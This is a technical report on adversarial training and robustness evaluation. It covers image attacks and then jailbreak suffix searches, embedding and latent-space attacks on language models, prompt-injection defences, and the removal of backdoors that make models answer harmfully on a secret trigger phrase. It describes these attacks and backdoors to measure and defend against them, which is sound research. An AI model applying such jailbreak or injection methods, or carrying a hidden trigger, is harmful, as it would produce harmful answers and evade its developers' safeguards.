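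However, gradient-free attacks can miss the same perturbations. In the two-peak example from the start of the report, 3.3% of the perturbation set has a higher loss than PGD's result, so a hundred random trials would find such a point 97% of the time. But random trials, like random restarts, are very unlikely to succeed when many pixels have to be right at once. Overconfidence also hampers attacks that rely only on predicted probabilities, as TextFooler does, so an evaluator should rescale the scores or use a loss that does not depend on their scale.

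Smooth behaviour during the attack is even weaker evidence. Durgule recorded the loss and the agreement between successive gradients at each PGD step, on 3,000 correctly labelled pictures per network. Both measures looked similar for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robustness. The number of steps before the label changed separated the networks better, but counting these steps is close to measuring accuracy under attack directly.

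Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a problem with a known answer. They keep the defended network's internal features but replace its last layer with a two-class classifier, which they train to put the clean input in one class and at least one chosen point within the perturbation set in the other. A damaging perturbation therefore exists, and an attack that cannot find one is too weak for this network. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test, while stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed it.

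The planted example tests the attack on the trained network's features, so it can detect masking that training has created in them. But replacing the last layer also changes the loss that the attack maximizes. The planted perturbation may be easier to find than the ones that fool the original network, and the replacement may remove masking that arose in the original last layer, such as extreme confidence.

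## Language models: searching over text

An attacker can change a pixel by any small amount, so attacks on images can follow the slope of the loss. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), and an attacker can only change whole tokens. Most adversarial training for these models aims to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers that its developers trained it to withhold.

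One common perturbation set contains every string of m tokens that an attacker could add to the end of a harmful request. This set is finite, so trying every string would find the attacker's best response. But with m = 20 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰ strings, or about 10⁹⁰.

Gradients are less useful for text than for images. The model turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector predicts the effect of a tiny change to it. But replacing a token moves the vector all the way to another token's embedding. Gradients can therefore only be used to pick candidate substitutions, and the search has to run the model to check whether they work.

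This means training takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) describe R2D2 as the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to a variety of attacks. They counted 2,565 runs of the model and five gradient computations for each adversarial example, even though R2D2 already used several shortcuts.

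The limit of m added tokens is also arbitrary. With images, a small ε ensures that the correct label stays the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that jailbreaks have no comparable natural limit, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt. They also report that people still find worse prompts than automated searches do. Whenever a person finds a worse prompt that the automated search was allowed to try, the search gap was not zero.

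### Scoring harm

No formula defines harm, so automated searches maximise a proxy, usually the probability of one particular harmful response or of an opening phrase that signals compliance. The proxy can differ from harm, much as cross-entropy can differ from misclassification, but here someone must also decide whether the model's answer is harmful. Researchers usually have another language model, called the judge, make this decision.

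Judges make mistakes in both directions. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) estimates from checking some results by hand that, in some cases, most of the attacks its judge counted as successful may have failed. Xhonneux and colleagues found harmful answers that their judge had passed as safe. When an attack makes an image classifier give a wrong label, that proves a vulnerability. With an unreliable judge, the measured success rate can be higher or lower than the attack's true success rate, so it isn't a strict lower limit on vulnerability.

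A model's answers are also partly random. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tried each prompt five times and averaged the results. Even when the average is low, a persistent attacker can succeed. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, an attacker who submits it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

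Rando and colleagues add that companies update many leading models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Stronger adaptive searches have overturned a number of published robustness figures. Rando and colleagues recommend studying smaller, formal problems, such as jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix, because researchers could at least measure progress on them.

### Moving the embeddings

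Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search over text by letting the attacker move the embeddings directly. Each token's embedding may move by a Euclidean distance of at most ε in any direction, whether or not the result corresponds to a real token. The attack takes ten signed gradient steps that raise the probability of a chosen harmful response. With δ̂ as the result, their method CAT ("continuous adversarial training") minimises

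−log p(refusal | x + δ̂) + log p(harmful response | x + δ̂) − log p(good answer | ordinary request),

where x now stands for the embeddings of a harmful request. The last term discourages the model from refusing everything. A second method, CAPO, drops this term and instead compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model.

CAPO and CAT each use a total of 20 forward and backward passes through the model to create an adversarial example, while R2D2 uses 2,570. Over all of training, R2D2 used about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and 700 times as many as CAT.

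The table shows how often two text attacks succeeded on 40 harmful requests before and after CAT. GCG searches for a suffix, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request.

| Model | GCG before | GCG after | PAIR before | PAIR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 17.5% | 90% | 77.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 70% | 5% | 27.5% | 15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

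Training on embeddings clearly helped against adversarial suffixes, but much less against rewritten requests. CAPO did better on Phi-3-mini, where GCG, PAIR and a third attack each failed on all 40 requests. With so few requests, each attack's true success rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Another kind of attack succeeded on 17.5% of the requests.

The perturbations seem to cause the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with the CAPO loss but without an attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 points with the attack. Training with a one-step attack lowered it by 62.5 points. They tested the one-step model only against GCG, so this result does not rule out the kind of collapse that one-step training can cause on images.

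They also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under the embedding attack and the loss under GCG, and suggest using the embedding attack, which takes less compute, as a proxy for GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation comes from only four models, all versions of Gemma. Both losses are also results of searches, either of which may be far from its maximum.

### Moving the activations

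Sheshadri and colleagues use latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations, the numbers that the network computes between its layers. They perturb activations because these may represent more abstract features than the embeddings do. In their jailbreak experiments, PGD perturbs four layers at once, at the positions of the prompt's tokens, with a separate Euclidean limit for each layer. PGD searches for perturbations that make a harmful response more likely, and training teaches the model to refuse despite them.

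They combined this method with embedding attacks and compared it with refusal training, which uses the same kind of loss but no attack. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rates were:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

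The combined method took nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2 took over 6,500 times as much on a similar model. The combined method also lowered the score on a broad test of knowledge from 63.9% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand, and they tested only models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

### When a continuous maximum bounds the text maximum

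If a continuous set contains the embeddings of every allowed text, the highest loss over the set is at least as high as the highest loss over those texts. A proven upper bound for the set would therefore hold for every allowed text, much as relaxations give bounds for image networks. But training on embeddings uses a few gradient steps, which may stop far below the highest loss over the set.

Suppose the attacker controls one token, the vocabulary has three tokens, and their embeddings are the single numbers −1, 0 and 1. Let the loss be piecewise linear, with these values:

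| Embedding | −1 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The worst token has a loss of 2 and the worst point between −1 and 1 has a loss of 3, so the continuous maximum is an upper bound on the worst token's loss. A gradient search with small steps that starts at 0 ends at 0.5 with a loss of 1.5, which is lower than the worst token's loss. The same search started at −1 ends with a loss of 3, which is higher than any token's loss. The search result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst loss for text.

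The sets used in practice do not contain the allowed texts. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε for Mistral-7B to 5% of the average length of an embedding. Two embeddings of that length at right angles are 1.41 lengths apart, or 28 times this radius. A ball that small would contain another token's embedding only if the two tokens had almost identical embeddings. Moving existing embeddings also cannot add a suffix, because a suffix makes the sequence longer. So even an exact maximum over these balls would prove nothing about suffixes, and the improvement against GCG is an empirical finding.

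If the set were large enough to contain every text, the upper bound would still be valid but useless. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on ε, the embedding attack broke every model, including the adversarially trained ones.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, nevertheless train with an infinite radius and limit the attack only by its number of steps. This leaves one fewer setting to tune, but it makes training depend on the search not finding the worst perturbation, which, with no limit on its size, would probably break the model whatever its parameters.

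### Theory from 2026

Fu and Wang offer what they describe as the first theoretical explanation of why training on embeddings protects against attacks on the input. They study a much simplified transformer with linear attention. Its prompt contains N worked examples of a linear regression problem, and the model must predict the answer to a new one. In training, the attacker moves the embedding of each example by up to ε. In the test, the attacker moves the last M examples themselves by up to ρ. The expected worst-case error in the test is then at most of the order of

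(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σₘᵢₙ⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, meaning the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and σₘᵢₙ is the smallest of them. With ten singular values of 1, for example, the fraction falls from 10 at ε = 0 to 0.59 at ε = 2.

This result shows that robustness can carry over from embeddings to inputs, but Fu and Wang avoid the search problem by replacing the inner maximum with an upper bound and analysing training on that bound. Their model therefore needs no attack and has no search gap. Their comparison between values of ε also treats the singular values as fixed, although training may change them.

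The constant matters too, because under their formula, for a fixed embedding matrix, the trained model's prediction shrinks to zero as ε grows. A model that always predicts zero is unaffected by the attacker but useless for regression, much like a chatbot that refuses every request.

A related trade-off appears in real models. When Fu and Wang applied CAT to Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4%, but the share of ordinary answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's fell from 91% to 16%. According to their theory, embedding matrices work better when their singular values are neither very large nor very small, so they added a penalty on the variance of the singular values. The penalty raised the share to 29% on Mistral-7B, with similar robustness, but lowered it from 46% to 30% on Llama-3.1-8B.

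These results are weak evidence for the theory. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 with the penalty and 0.5 without it, and this difference could explain some of the better answers. Changing the strength of the penalty also had little consistent effect.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Fu and colleagues found theoretical and practical evidence in 2025 that training on suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer ones. Training on 20-token suffixes might then help against suffixes of 400 tokens times an unknown constant.

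Even if every search were exact, a model could resist every perturbation of its training prompts and still answer an ordinary rewording of the same request. To address this, Hu and colleagues use a second language model to generate varied prompts that fit a given harmful response, then apply embedding attacks to those prompts. They prove that the average robust loss on generated prompts differs from the average on real ones by at most 2Bτ, where B bounds the size of the robust loss and τ is the average total variation distance between the generated and real prompts for a given response. With B = 5 and τ = 0.1, the difference is at most 1.

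The theorem assumes the exact robust loss, so it does not cover the error of the embedding attack. Their training data also has a different distribution from the one in the theorem, because they generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 most effective.

### Training on real text

An advantage of searching over text is that an attacker could actually use any prompt it finds. The loss on that prompt is therefore a lower bound on the worst loss for text. *MixAT* (2025) combines text attacks with embedding attacks to get some of this advantage with less computation.

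*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on text found by search to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. A successful attack is easier to define here than with jailbreaks, because one can check whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. The search produces up to 240 candidates for each training example and keeps the best.

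Chen and colleagues also change the training loss. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, penalised the model for moving away from the undefended model's behaviour on injected inputs, which is the behaviour that training is supposed to remove. Their loss instead compares the model's behaviour with that of the undefended model on the same input without the injection.

With 800 attempts allowed per task, the strongest attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against the paper's 27-billion-parameter model and on 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Adversarial training alone reduced success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and the new loss reduced them further.

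### Describing an input instead of writing it

Some damaging inputs may be impossible for any search to produce. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains the prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but an adversary may be unable to find them, even though it could describe the class of prompts that contain them.

In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary describes a class of inputs, and training penalises the model if it would probably behave unacceptably on an input from that class. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2019, and Evan Hubinger developed it the same year in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Hubinger was concerned about an advanced AI system that performs well in training but behaves unacceptably on some input after deployment.

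The risk from a class of inputs is the probability that an input belongs to it, multiplied by the probability that the model behaves unacceptably on such an input. If one input in a million belongs to the class and the model fails on half of those, the class accounts for about 500 failures in a billion inputs.

Turning this into a guarantee would require a proof that the classes together include every input on which the final model could behave unacceptably, and an upper bound on the risk from each class. The total risk would then be at most the sum of these bounds. If the adversary overlooks a class, the sum doesn't cover failures there, and the search gap remains, now between the classes the adversary described and the worst one it could have described.

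Bounding the risk from a class of inputs is hard when nobody can write down a member of the class and run the model on it. The bound would have to come from analyzing the model's internal workings, which is why Hubinger considers progress in understanding them essential.

Latent adversarial training is a practical method related to this proposal. A pattern of activations can represent every input that would produce it, although there may be no such input. Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether this training can remove a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. They used five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appeared in the prompt, and scored the answers with a reward model that rates safer answers higher.

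For one trigger phrase, the average score with the phrase present was −10.1 before training, −4.3 after ordinary preference training and 2.5 after the same training with latent attacks. For another, latent attacks raised the score only to 0.0, compared with 3.9 when the phrase was absent, so some of the backdoor probably remained. Sheshadri and colleagues could detect this difference only because they knew the phrase.
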